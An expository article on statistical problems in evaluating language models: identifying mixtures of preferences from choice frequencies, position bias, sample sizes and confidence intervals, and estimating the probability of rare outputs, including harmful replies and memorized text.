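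Economists have known about this problem since at least 1986, when Salvador Barberá and Prasanta Pattanaik published an example that *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) cites. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) credits the classic example to Peter Fishburn in 1998. The problem starts at four options because there are then more unknown probabilities than independent choice frequencies. Four options have 24 orderings, whose probabilities must sum to 1, so there are 23 unknowns. Each of the six pairs gives one independent frequency, each of the four menus of three gives two, and the full menu gives three, for a total of 17. Three options have five unknowns and five independent frequencies, while five options have 119 unknowns and only 49 independent frequencies.

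The choice frequencies in the four-option example don't show how one choice is related to another. In the model that uses abcd and badc, a run that favours a over b also favours c over d. In the model that uses abdc and bacd, a run that favours a over b favours d over c. An evaluator who could observe both choices under the same draw would immediately know which model it was, but each separate run draws a new ordering.

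An evaluator can get two choices from one draw by asking a language model to rank all four options, or by asking both questions in one conversation. In the second method, the model may adjust its second answer to fit its first. If the reasoning is visible, the evaluator can also let the model reason about all four options once, then start two independent continuations from that text, one for each pair. This works only if the reasoning settles the ordering before the continuations begin.

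Assumptions about the orderings can also help. Wang (2026) notes in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* that Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu obtained a unique answer in 2017 for "single-crossing" models. In these models, the possible orderings can be arranged in a line, perhaps from cautious to bold, so that each pair of options swaps places at most once along it. The orderings abcd, abdc and badc fit this pattern, but adding bacd would break it, because some pair would then swap twice. If only the first three occur, the share of runs that favour c over d is the probability of abcd, the share that favour b over a is the probability of badc, and abdc has the rest. But the choice frequencies from all the menus could be the same even if bacd occurred, so the evaluator needs some other reason to exclude it.

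### Mixtures of Luce rules

A chooser may also switch between several sets of Luce weights. The Plackett–Luce model is the procedure described above for building a ranking by repeated draws from one set of weights. A mixture of $k$ such models first picks one of $k$ sets of weights at random and then uses that set to draw a ranking.

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, asked when the probabilities of all complete rankings determine the sets of weights and how often each applies. They prove that $k$ components are not identified when there are $2k-1$ or fewer options. For two components, this means three options or fewer. The recipe in their proof yields the following pair of mixtures:

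| Mixture | Share of runs | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| One | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Two | 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Two | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both mixtures rank A first in 52% of runs, second in 29.3% and last in 18.7%. B and C are interchangeable throughout, so each of the six rankings has the same probability in both mixtures. But A always has the largest weight in Mixture One, while a fifth of the runs in Mixture Two come from weights that give B and C each twice the weight of A. An evaluator can't tell whether that minority exists, even from unlimited complete rankings.

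Two components are identifiable with four or more options. For larger mixtures, Zhao and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the components are identifiable except for a negligible fraction (measure zero) of possible weights and shares. This result requires $m \geq 6$ options and covers up to $\lfloor (m-2)/2 \rfloor!$ components, which is six when $m = 8$. They also warn against reading too much into fitted components. In 2008, Gormley and Murphy fitted four components to Irish election data with five options and interpreted them as voting blocs. Four components are not identifiable with fewer than eight options, and even the weaker result requires at least six, so a different set of blocs might fit the data equally well.

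Evaluators usually have choices from menus rather than complete rankings. Zhao and Xia (2019) show in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* that choices from menus of up to $2k-1$ options cannot identify $k$ components, however many options there are overall. Identifying two components therefore requires menus of at least four options, and menus of two, three and four together are enough. The proof uses the subtraction from the three-option example to recover how often each pair of options takes the top two places. The paper left open the conditions for three or more components.

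The theorem is consistent with the earlier example, in which choice frequencies on every menu drawn from four options failed to separate two mixtures of two orderings. The theorem requires every option to have a positive weight, whereas a strict ordering is the limit in which each option's weight is negligible next to the one above it. Near that limit, identification still guarantees that some difference exists, but that difference may be too small to detect in a practical number of runs. If each option has 100 times the weight of the next, the abcd–badc mixture and the abdc–bacd mixture differ by no more than about half a percentage point on any menu.

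Knowing how each component behaves makes the task much easier. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, study data from a single menu. Their types may be different people or different states of one chooser, so the results could also apply to a language model whose reasoning takes different routes. If $\pi$ lists the shares of the types and $M$ has one column of choice probabilities for each type, the observed frequencies are $p = M\pi$. They prove that if each type can be paired with a different option that it sometimes chooses, this equation determines $\pi$ for almost all values of $M$. Without such a pairing, the equation never determines $\pi$.

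In the earlier reasoning example, an evaluator who knew the two types of text had probabilities of yes of 0.98 and 0.06 could therefore calculate their shares from the overall 75%. With a third type of reasoning text, the yes-or-no frequencies would not be enough, because there would be more types than answers. Kops and colleagues also show that, under further conditions, an evaluator who observes choices on several occasions can recover the types' choice probabilities as well as their shares.

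### Averages over option orders

Sometimes the evaluator creates the mixture. Language models may favour an option because of its position in a list, so evaluators often present each menu in every order and average the results. If a model always picks the first option, and tea and coffee are each listed first in half the runs, it chooses each drink half the time, as an indifferent model would.

If the evaluator keeps only balanced totals, adding menus won't distinguish this model from an indifferent one. On every menu, each option has an equal share of the total. A Luce rule with equal weights gives exactly these frequencies, so the model would pass any test of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Separating the frequencies by order distinguishes the two models, because tea's share is 100% in one order and 0% in the other for this model, but 50% in both for an indifferent model.

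Position can distort a balanced average even when the model has a preference. Suppose a model's odds for tea over coffee would be 3:1 without a position effect, and that being listed first multiplies an option's odds by nine. Tea then has odds of 27:1 when it comes first and 1:3 when it comes second, or shares of 96.4% and 25%. The balanced share is about 61%, although odds of 3:1 correspond to 75%. If position multiplies the odds by a constant, the geometric mean of the two odds, $\sqrt{27 \times 1/3} = 3$, recovers the preference. This calculation requires the separate results for each order, because many other combinations of preference and position effect would produce the same pooled share of 61%.

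Balancing is still worthwhile because it stops the list order from favouring one option. Pooling the answers afterwards causes the loss. Averaging over wordings, languages or levels of reasoning causes the same problem, and keeping a separate tally for each condition also solves it.

### Unobserved menus

The results so far assume that the evaluator knows which menu the model chose from each time, but records of ordinary use may not include this. For example, a company might know how often its assistant recommended each product, and how often each set of products was in stock, without knowing what was in stock for each recommendation.

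Azrieli and Rehbeck (2025), in *Marginal stochastic choice*, study data of this kind, which show only how often each menu is offered and each option's total share of choices. In their example, the pairs {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c} are offered equally often. Someone who always picks a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c} picks each option a third of the time. Someone who makes the opposite choice from every pair produces the same totals.

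Such totals are also almost useless for testing theories of choice. Azrieli and Rehbeck prove that some random utility model fits any set of totals, as long as the options in every group are chosen at least as many times as there were menus offering nothing outside that group. The Luce rule fits essentially all of these totals too, but unlike the random utility model, it often leaves only one possible set of weights.

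In the example with three pairs, equal weights are the only Luce weights that fit the totals. An evaluator who assumed the Luce rule would therefore conclude that the chooser is indifferent within every pair, even though it makes the same choice from each pair every time. The evaluator could not detect this error from the totals, because they fit the Luce rule perfectly.

An analyst can infer even less about the mixture when the frequencies of the menus are also unknown and may depend on who is choosing. Epstein and Patel (2024), in *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, describe every distribution of decision rules that could have produced the observed choices. These distributions form a range bounded by a finite list of linear inequalities, and the range narrows as the analyst knows more about how the menus arise. With no such knowledge, almost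 any choice data would fit.

### Menus assigned by an interested party

Recording every menu doesn't solve the problem if the menus depend on the chooser's preferences. Wang gives the example of a food-delivery platform with a sushi restaurant, a pizzeria and a new, expensive sushi restaurant that nobody orders from. Half the customers prefer the ordinary sushi restaurant and half prefer the pizzeria. The platform usually shows the new restaurant to customers who have ordered sushi before, so sushi lovers see the longer menu with probability 0.9 and pizza lovers with probability 0.1.

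No customer's choice depends on which menu appears. If the platform showed everyone the same menu, ordinary sushi would get 50% of the orders, whichever menu it was. But only 10% of customers who see the short menu order from the ordinary sushi restaurant, compared with 90% of those who see the long menu. From these frequencies alone, the expensive restaurant appears to be a decoy that makes ordinary sushi more attractive, which would violate the random utility model.

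Wang proves that any choice frequencies could have come from a population of rational choosers with fixed orderings, provided that the menus they saw depended on their preferences. An apparent violation of the random utility model is therefore evidence against it only if menus were assigned independently of preferences.

Knowing how often each menu was used recovers some of the lost information. In the example, each menu accounts for half the orders. Customers who chose ordinary sushi from the short menu are 5% of the total, and those who chose it from the long menu are 45%. Both groups rank it above pizza, and everyone else ranks pizza above it, so exactly 50% would choose it if everyone had the short menu. If everyone had the long menu, the 45% would still choose it, but the 5% might switch to the expensive restaurant, which their menu did not include. The share would therefore be between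 45% and 50%, which rules out a decoy effect.

Under stronger assumptions, data from several markets can give exact answers. The mix of preferences must differ enough between markets, the platform must assign menus by the same rule in every market, and that rule may depend on a customer's preferences only through the choice the platform expects the customer to make from the menu.

Evaluators who run their own prompts can avoid this problem by assigning menus at random. The problem remains when they analyse conversations with real users, or let a model's earlier replies decide which options it sees next. For example, if an evaluator adds another sushi restaurant after the model praises sushi, the longer menu will appear mostly in runs that already favoured sushi.

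### Averages over models

Researchers also average over different models. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models 96 prompts that ask for a one-word answer, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. For "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". That figure alone could mean that 46% of models always say it and the rest never do, or that every model says it 46% of the time.

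One answer per model could never settle this, even with an unlimited number of models. Let $p$ be the probability that a given model says "serendipity", and write $E[p]$ for its average over all models. A single answer from each model reveals only $E[p]$, which is 0.46 in both cases. Repeated answers from the same model do separate them:

| Runs per model, all "serendipity" | If 46% of models always say it | If every model says it 46% of the time |
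|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 46% | 21% |
| 4 | 46% | 4.5% |
| 8 | 46% | 0.2% |

The general rule follows from the same reasoning. If a model's runs are independent, the chance that $j$ of them all produce the word is $p^j$, and its average over models is $E[p^j]$, the $j$th moment of the spread. With $m$ runs per model, an evaluator can calculate this for every $j$ up to $m$. If a model says the word $c$ times, the fraction of its groups of $j$ runs that consist only of "serendipity" is $\binom{c}{j}/\binom{m}{j}$, and the average of this fraction over many models approaches $E[p^j]$. Nothing beyond the $m$th moment is available, because the chance of each possible count is

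$$P(c) = \binom{m}{c} E\!\left[p^c (1-p)^{m-c}\right],$$

which contains no power of $p$ higher than $m$.

Very different spreads can share their first few moments. Suppose that half of all models say a word with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.8. Alternatively, suppose that 18% of models never say it, 18% always do, and the remaining 64% say it half the time. The first three moments are 0.5, 0.34 and 0.26 in both cases, so three runs per model cannot distinguish these spreads. Four runs can, but the difference is small, since 20.6% of models would say the word all four times under the first spread and 22% under the second. With 105 models, the standard error of such a percentage is about four points, which is larger than that difference.

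If the models fall into $k$ groups with the same probability within each group, $2k-1$ runs per model are enough to identify the groups' probabilities and sizes. There are $2k-1$ unknowns, and two different sets of at most $k$ groups cannot share all of their first $2k-1$ moments. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reused the original census, which had four runs per prompt from each of 44 models. Four runs are enough to identify two groups, and eight would be enough for four.

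The real models differ in how much their answers vary. Over eight runs of each prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 gave about 1.2 different answers on average, while Hermes 4 70B gave about 5.7. Even closely related models can differ. DeepSeek's v3-0324 gave eight identical answers to 35 of the 96 prompts, but its successor, v3.2, did so for only seven.

The census also measures how unusual each model's answers are, in bits, with a higher score for answers that other models rarely give. A model can score high because it has a stable but unusual favourite, or because its answers vary so much that they often include rare words. Asking all the models again at temperature 0 should have removed most of the variation, but 47 of the 105 services returned answers as varied as before. Parikh therefore also scored only each model's most frequent answer to each prompt. WizardLM-2's score fell from 3.04 to 1.95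 bits, so much of its apparent originality came from variation between runs. Claude Fable 5's score barely changed, from 1.76 to 1.81 bits, because it has stable favourites that few other models share, such as gouda when asked for a cheese.

The comparison with people has a similar difficulty. Parikh used older surveys in which American students listed members of a category, and took each student's first response. Over 20 categories, the most common answer accounted for an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. The models' figure combines variation within and between models, whereas each student contributed only one answer. Parikh therefore repeated the comparison for the 14 categories with complete human data, counting only each model's most frequent answer. The top answer then received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students' responses. This comparison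 is fairer, but a student's first response is a single draw and may not be that student's most frequent answer. We can't tell from the surveys how much the students' answers would still vary if each student had answered many times and only their most frequent answer counted.

For a single model, the evaluator can collect more samples. Parikh asked the open model OLMo 3.1 32B to pick a word about 200 times after each stage of its training. The model never produced "serendipity" before supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model is trained on example replies. It produced the word in 14% of runs after that stage, and in 7% and 2% after the next two. Eight runs would have been too few to measure these rates, because a model that produces "serendipity" 14% of the time has about a 30% chance of never producing it in eight runs.

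## Statistical results: how many samples are enough

If a model produces "serendipity" in 28 of 200 runs, the word's true rate could plausibly be as low as 10% or as high as 19%. More runs would narrow this range. The number needed depends mostly on how rare the answer is and whether the evaluator cares about one prompt or a whole class of questions.

### The error of a single frequency

Give each run the value 1 if it produces a particular answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the answer has probability $p$, this value has mean $p$. Its square is the same number, so it also has mean $p$, and the variance is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. The variances of $n$ independent runs add up, and dividing the total count by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$. The observed share $\hat p$ therefore has the standard error

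$$\text{SE}(\hat p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of $\hat p$, with the standard error calculated using $\hat p$ in place of the unknown $p$. This works badly when $p$ is near 0 or 1. If an answer has a probability of 2%, ten runs will not contain it 82% of the time. The estimated standard error is then zero, and the interval shrinks to the point 0.

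The Wilson interval avoids this by keeping the true $p$ in the standard error. It contains every value of $p$ that lies within $z = 1.96$ of its own standard errors from the observed share, which means every $p$ with $(\hat p - p)^2 \le z^2 p(1-p)/n$. Solving this quadratic inequality gives the limits

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

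The table shows both intervals when the count is as close as possible to its expected value.

| True probability | Runs | Standard error (points) | Count | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 15.8 | 5 | 19.0% to 81.0% | 23.7% to 76.3% |
| 50% | 100 | 5.0 | 50 | 40.2% to 59.8% | 40.4% to 59.6% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1.6 | 500 | 46.9% to 53.1% | 46.9% to 53.1% |
| 2% | 10 | 4.4 | 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 27.8% |
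| 2% | 100 | 1.4 | 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 0.4 | 20 | 1.1% to 2.9% | 1.3% to 3.1% |

Ten times as many runs make the standard error only about three times smaller. The rare answer has the smaller standard error in percentage points, but the larger one relative to its probability. After 100 runs, its standard error is 70% of its probability.

For a margin of error $\varepsilon$, the simple interval requires about $z^2 p(1-p)/\varepsilon^2$ runs. In the worst case, $p = 0.5$, a margin of ten percentage points requires 96 runs, five points requires 384 and one point requires 9,604. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, used this formula as a rough guide when they chose 100 runs per question to measure how often a model answers correctly, the frequency against which they tested confidence estimates. To check their choice, they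 drew 200 responses per question, took 1,000 random subsets of each size from 10 to 190, and recomputed their results. The error scores and the ranking of the estimation methods had mostly stabilized by 100 runs.

This check concerns averages over many questions, where errors in individual frequencies partly cancel. The estimate for a single question that the model gets right half the time can still be off by ten points. Yang and colleagues also report a standard error of about 0.0056 after 100 runs on a mathematics contest. A single question could have an error that small only if the model almost always or almost never solved it, so the figure is presumably for the contest average.

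Sampling noise does not cancel out when errors are squared. When an evaluator compares a confidence estimate with a frequency $\hat p$ from $k$ runs, the noise adds $p(1-p)/k$ to the expected squared difference, or up to 0.0025 for 100 runs. Subtracting $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(k-1)$ corrects this on average. Yang and colleagues point out that the correction is the same for every method, so it does not change how the methods rank.

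### Several options at once

With $k$ options, the total variation distance between the observed and true distributions is half the sum of the errors in the individual shares. The average size of each error cannot exceed its standard error, so the expected distance satisfies

$$E[\text{TV}] \le \frac12 \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n}} \le \frac12\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{n}}.$$

The second inequality holds because the sum is largest when every option has probability $1/k$. For four options and 100 runs, the bound is 0.087. Lowering the bound to 0.05 takes 300 runs with four options and 900 with ten. The expected distance is somewhat smaller than the bound, about 0.07 for four equally likely options and 100 runs.

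On average, two batches of answers to the same prompt from the same model differ from each other by more than either differs from the true answer distribution, because both contain sampling error. With four equally likely options and 100 runs in each batch, the expected distance between the batches is about 0.10. An evaluator who measures a distance of 0.10 between two prompts in this setting has therefore not shown that their answer distributions differ.

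In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the best music album ever. They ran most versions of the prompt 50 times and counted a change in the leading album's share if it exceeded six percentage points. They describe this tolerance as purely descriptive, and sampling noise alone can exceed it. If the true share is 90%, two batches of 50 from the same distribution will differ by more than six points about a quarter of the time.

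For example, when the prompt described the user as a woman, the leading album's share at temperature 1.3 rose from 44 of 50 runs to 48. The paper labels the album's lead "Reinforced", but the rise is only about 1.5 standard errors. The evidence is much stronger across all three temperatures combined, where the total rose from 130 of 150 runs to 147, a difference of 3.7 standard errors.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino also ran two versions of the prompt 300 times and used the bootstrap to see how many runs were necessary. The bootstrap draws new samples from the observed distribution as if it were the true one, in this case 1,000 samples of each size. The spread of the results shows how much an estimate would vary if someone repeated the experiment. The frequencies became steadier as the samples grew, but more slowly for the prompt with many answers than for the one with two. They conclude that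 no single number of runs suits every prompt. Their bootstrap cannot show the effect of answers missing from the original 300 runs, because it only redraws observed answers.

### More runs or more questions

Often the target is an average over many possible questions, such as how often a model agrees with political statements in general. An evaluator then has two sources of error, the choice of questions and the randomness of the runs. If the evaluator draws $N$ questions at random and runs each one $R$ times, the average share of yes answers has variance

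$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the true probabilities across questions, and $\mu_w$ is the average of $p(1-p)$, the variance within a question. More runs per question reduce only the second term.

Suppose the probability of yes averages 60% across questions, with $\sigma_b^2 = 0.09$ and $\mu_w = 0.15$, and the evaluator can run the model at most 1,000 times.

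| Questions | Runs per question | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.5 |

Even unlimited runs of the ten questions would leave a standard error of 9.5 points. The same formula applies to wordings of one question if the evaluator wants the average over wordings, with $N$ as the number of wordings. In an example from Garcia-Lorite and Merino, the model named several different albums when one prompt described the user as Nigerian and the next asked for the best album. When the description and the question were in the same prompt, all 300 runs named the same album.

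Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both variances in a test of programming ability. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from the website LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. On average, a model's five runs on a problem all succeeded or all failed 80% of the time, so repeated runs could remove little noise. Compared with one run per problem, unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the most variable one.

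Treating all the runs as one large sample gave intervals of the wrong width. For estimating performance on new problems, the interval was about half as wide as it should have been, because five runs of one problem are not equivalent to five independent problems. For estimating performance on the same 99 problems, the interval was about twice as wide as necessary, because it included the fixed differences between problems as random noise. With appropriate intervals for new problems, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

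These figures come from one benchmark at a low temperature, 0.3 for most of the models. Higher temperatures or more problems of middling difficulty would make repetition more useful. So would a high cost of writing new problems. If a new problem costs $c_p$ and a run costs $c_g$, the best number of runs per problem is

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_w\, c_p}{\sigma_b^2\, c_g}}.$$

On this benchmark, running each problem more than once becomes worthwhile when adding a new problem takes more resources than about 3.5 runs. Even below that threshold, an evaluator needs a few repeats to estimate the two variances separately, because one run per problem gives only their sum. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot study with two or three runs per problem.

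None of this applies when the goal is to estimate each prompt's answer distribution. Running 1,000 questions once each gives a good overall average but almost no information about the answer distribution for any one question.

The statistics behind these results are old, but evaluators of language models adopted them only recently. As Zhou and colleagues recount, Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) derived standard errors for questions that come in related groups and gave advice on repeated sampling. Bowyer and colleagues (2025) then showed that intervals based on the normal distribution fail on small benchmarks, and they advise in their paper's title against using such intervals with fewer than "a few hundred datapoints".

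Bayesian methods are an alternative for small samples. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) fitted hierarchical Bayesian models to evaluation data. Such a model estimates how probabilities vary across questions and uses that variation to adjust the estimate for each question. In the example with 60% yes, suppose that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The mean and variance imply the parameters 1 and 2/3. After five runs that all say no, the estimated probability of yes is $(1 + 0)/(1 + 2/3 + 5)$, or 15%, instead of 0%. After five runs that all say yes, it is 90% instead of 100%. The adjustment improves estimates on average across questions, but it can make the estimate for an unusual question worse, and it relies on the beta distribution describing the probabilities reasonably well.

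### Open-ended answers

When a question has no fixed list of options, the sample may miss some answers, and a simple tally gives those answers a probability of zero. The Good–Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates their combined probability from the number of answers that appear exactly once. If $f_1$ answers appear once in $n$ runs, the estimated probability that the next run gives a new answer is $f_1/n$.

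An answer with probability $p_i$ appears exactly once in $n$ runs with probability $n p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$. If $f_1$ is the number of answers that appear exactly once, the expected value of $f_1/n$ is therefore $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. The expected total probability of the answers still unseen after $n$ runs is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n}$, which is almost the same sum.

In one version of the album experiment, the prompt included the statement that the user disliked *The Dark Side of the Moon*. In 50 runs at temperature 2, the model named seven albums, and the paper's reported shares and entropy fit only the counts 30, 11, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Three albums appeared once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of unseen albums is 3/50, or 6%. The longer experiment, with 300 runs, produced 11 albums. The estimate could not have predicted the number of albums, because the 6% might belong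 to a single album or be spread over fifty.

Entropy calculated from observed frequencies is too low on average, partly because of these missing answers. The extreme case is a single run, which always gives an entropy of zero. More generally, entropy is a concave function, so random errors in the frequencies lower it on average even when every answer has appeared. For a list of $K$ possible answers and a large sample, the shortfall is about

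$$\frac{K-1}{2n \ln 2} \text{ bits}.$$

In the album example, entropy was 1.74 bits after 50 runs and 1.85 bits after 300. Adding the correction, with the number of observed albums as $K$, gives 1.83 and 1.88 bits, which cuts the gap between the two estimates by about half. The correction is too small if many answers remain unseen, because the observed $K$ is then too low. This bias matters most in comparisons between models or prompts with different numbers of runs, since the one with fewer runs tends to look less varied.

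All these quantities also depend on how the evaluator groups answers. At temperature 1.3, Garcia-Lorite and Merino told the model that the user loved music and asked it to name and justify an album in 20 words. All 50 replies were different texts, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next reply is a new text is 100%. But the replies named only five albums. The reported shares imply that two of these appeared once each, so the estimated chance of a new album is 4%. Both estimates are sensible, and which one to use depends on whether the evaluator is counting texts or albums. Grouping never increases entropy, and grouping too coarsely hides real differences.

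The choice of parser can also determine a test's result. In another test from the same paper, the model had to classify a borrower's risk and explain why. In some runs it began with "High risk" but corrected this to medium, the right answer, during the explanation. A parser that extracts only the first classification would mark those runs wrong, while one that takes the whole reply into account would mark every run right.

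### Answers too rare to sample

If an answer has probability $p$, the chance that it never appears in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three. When an answer does not appear in 100 runs, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3%. After 3,000 runs without a case, the limit is 0.1%. That may still be too high for a dangerous answer from a model that handles millions of requests.

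The same calculation gives the number of runs needed to see an answer at least once with 95% probability, which is about 300 for an answer with probability 1%. Estimating an answer's probability takes far more runs, because the relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{np}$. Reducing it to 10% requires the answer to appear about 100 times, which takes about 100,000 runs if its probability is 0.1%.

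Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed by replacing the original distribution $P$ with a distribution $Q$ in which the event is common. Each draw $y$ that produces the event counts as $P(y)/Q(y)$ instead of 1, and other draws count as 0. The average over all draws has the right expected value as long as $Q$ gives some probability to every way the event can occur. Suppose an event has probability 0.001 under $P$ and 0.5 under $Q$, and every case has the same weight, 0.002. After 1,000 draws, the relative error is about 3%, compared with 100% for ordinary sampling. In practice the weights are unequal. If $Q$ rarely produces one of the important ways the event can occur, a set of draws will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low.

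Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this approach on a related problem. They fixed the temperature at 0, so each input had one output, and asked how often a random input would make the model choose a particular next token. This probability is an average over prompts, not an answer distribution for one prompt. They used three small models with one to four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. For each pairing of model and input type, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities and selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of the tokens even once.

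Two forms of importance sampling have been tried. The first keeps the input tokens independent of each other but makes a token more likely if it tends to raise the target's score. The second takes a random walk through complete inputs and spends more time on those with a high target score, so it can also find tokens that raise the score only in combination. Both methods have to find inputs that produce the target.

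Activation extrapolation needs no such input. It fits a distribution to the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the target would have the highest score. The simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The more elaborate version splits the model's final internal vector into two parts and pairs each input's first part with every input's second part. This turns 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the result is correct only if the two parts are independent.

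Importance sampling was generally more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both were better than a constant guess, which stood in for ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$. The score depends only on the ratio $p/q$ and penalizes underestimates more heavily. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4.

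Two features of the test limit what it shows about accuracy. The researchers rescaled each method's estimates to fit known probabilities, which an evaluator would not have for a new rare event. The smallest true probabilities were also uncertain, since a token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because training a model to lower such an estimate could suppress behaviour that no search has found.

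*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with adaptive sampling in the space of activations. Other successors, such as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), deal directly with random replies. That paper treats a reply as the path of a random process that adds one token at a time, so evaluators can use methods for rare events in other random processes. In one such method, the evaluator splits a partial reply that seems likely to lead to the event into two copies, each with half the weight, and continues them independently. This puts more of the effort into relevant replies, and the weights keep the estimate correct.

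Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a method of this kind in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They sample only from the original model, use its internal activations to identify promising beginnings, and report better efficiency and reliability than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks. The ideal guide for choosing beginnings would be the probability that a partial reply eventually leads to the event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that learning this probability is itself a rare-event problem, because ordinary runs contain so few examples of the event, so it uses a guide that only has to rank partial replies roughly.

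### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ask what will happen when a model receives many more prompts than an evaluator can test. Each prompt has its own probability of producing a harmful reply, and a few prompts may account for most of the risk. The paper's method estimates this probability for each test prompt, then extrapolates from the ten highest values to the larger number of prompts.

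They first convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Results from extreme-value theory, the study of maxima and minima in large samples, suggest that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score should follow a straight line at the upper end. If that line is $a\psi + b$, the score exceeded by one prompt in $n$ is

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

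(The paper's printed solution has the wrong sign for $b$.) Converting back to probabilities shows that $-\log p$ falls as a power of $n$. For instance, if $-\log p$ is 10 for the top prompt in 100 and 8 for the top prompt in 1,000, it shrinks by a fifth with every tenfold increase in $n$. The forecast for the top prompt in 100,000 is then $8 \times 0.8^2 = 5.12$, a probability of about 0.6%, compared with 0.005% for the top prompt in 100.

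Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They generated 100,000 requests per substance and used 100, 500 or 1,000 of them to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, this was the probability of a specific harmful text or keyword, which they could calculate from token probabilities without sampling.

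The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the first method.

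The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. An attacker who learns from failed attempts would violate this assumption. The straight line may not hold beyond the tested range, and it is sensitive to chance because it is based on ten points. Even a good forecast for the worst prompt does not cover every risk, since many small probabilities can add up. If 100,000 prompts each have a 0.001% chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 63%.

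### Searching for likely texts

A third approach finds some of the texts that count as an answer and adds up their exact probabilities. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, use it to measure how often a model reproduces passages from its training data exactly or almost exactly. They give the model 50 tokens of a passage and estimate the probability that its next 50 tokens match the original with at most five insertions, deletions or substitutions. The model's token probabilities give the probability of any one continuation, but far too many continuations qualify to check them all.

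Their method builds continuations token by token and keeps the 20 most likely beginnings at each step. At the last step it returns up to 800 complete continuations. The researchers add the probabilities of those that are close enough to the original. The sum is a lower bound on the probability that the model produces such a continuation, because the search may miss some. It has no sampling error, and the method takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary runs.

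For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the exact original had a probability of 14%, and the bound for all close versions was 72%. For another passage with a much lower probability, the bound was about 0.01, which was 89% of an estimate from 10,000 ordinary samples. For 1.42% of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, the largest model in one series had a probability of at least 0.001 of reproducing the passage exactly. Counting near matches raised that share to 2.57%.

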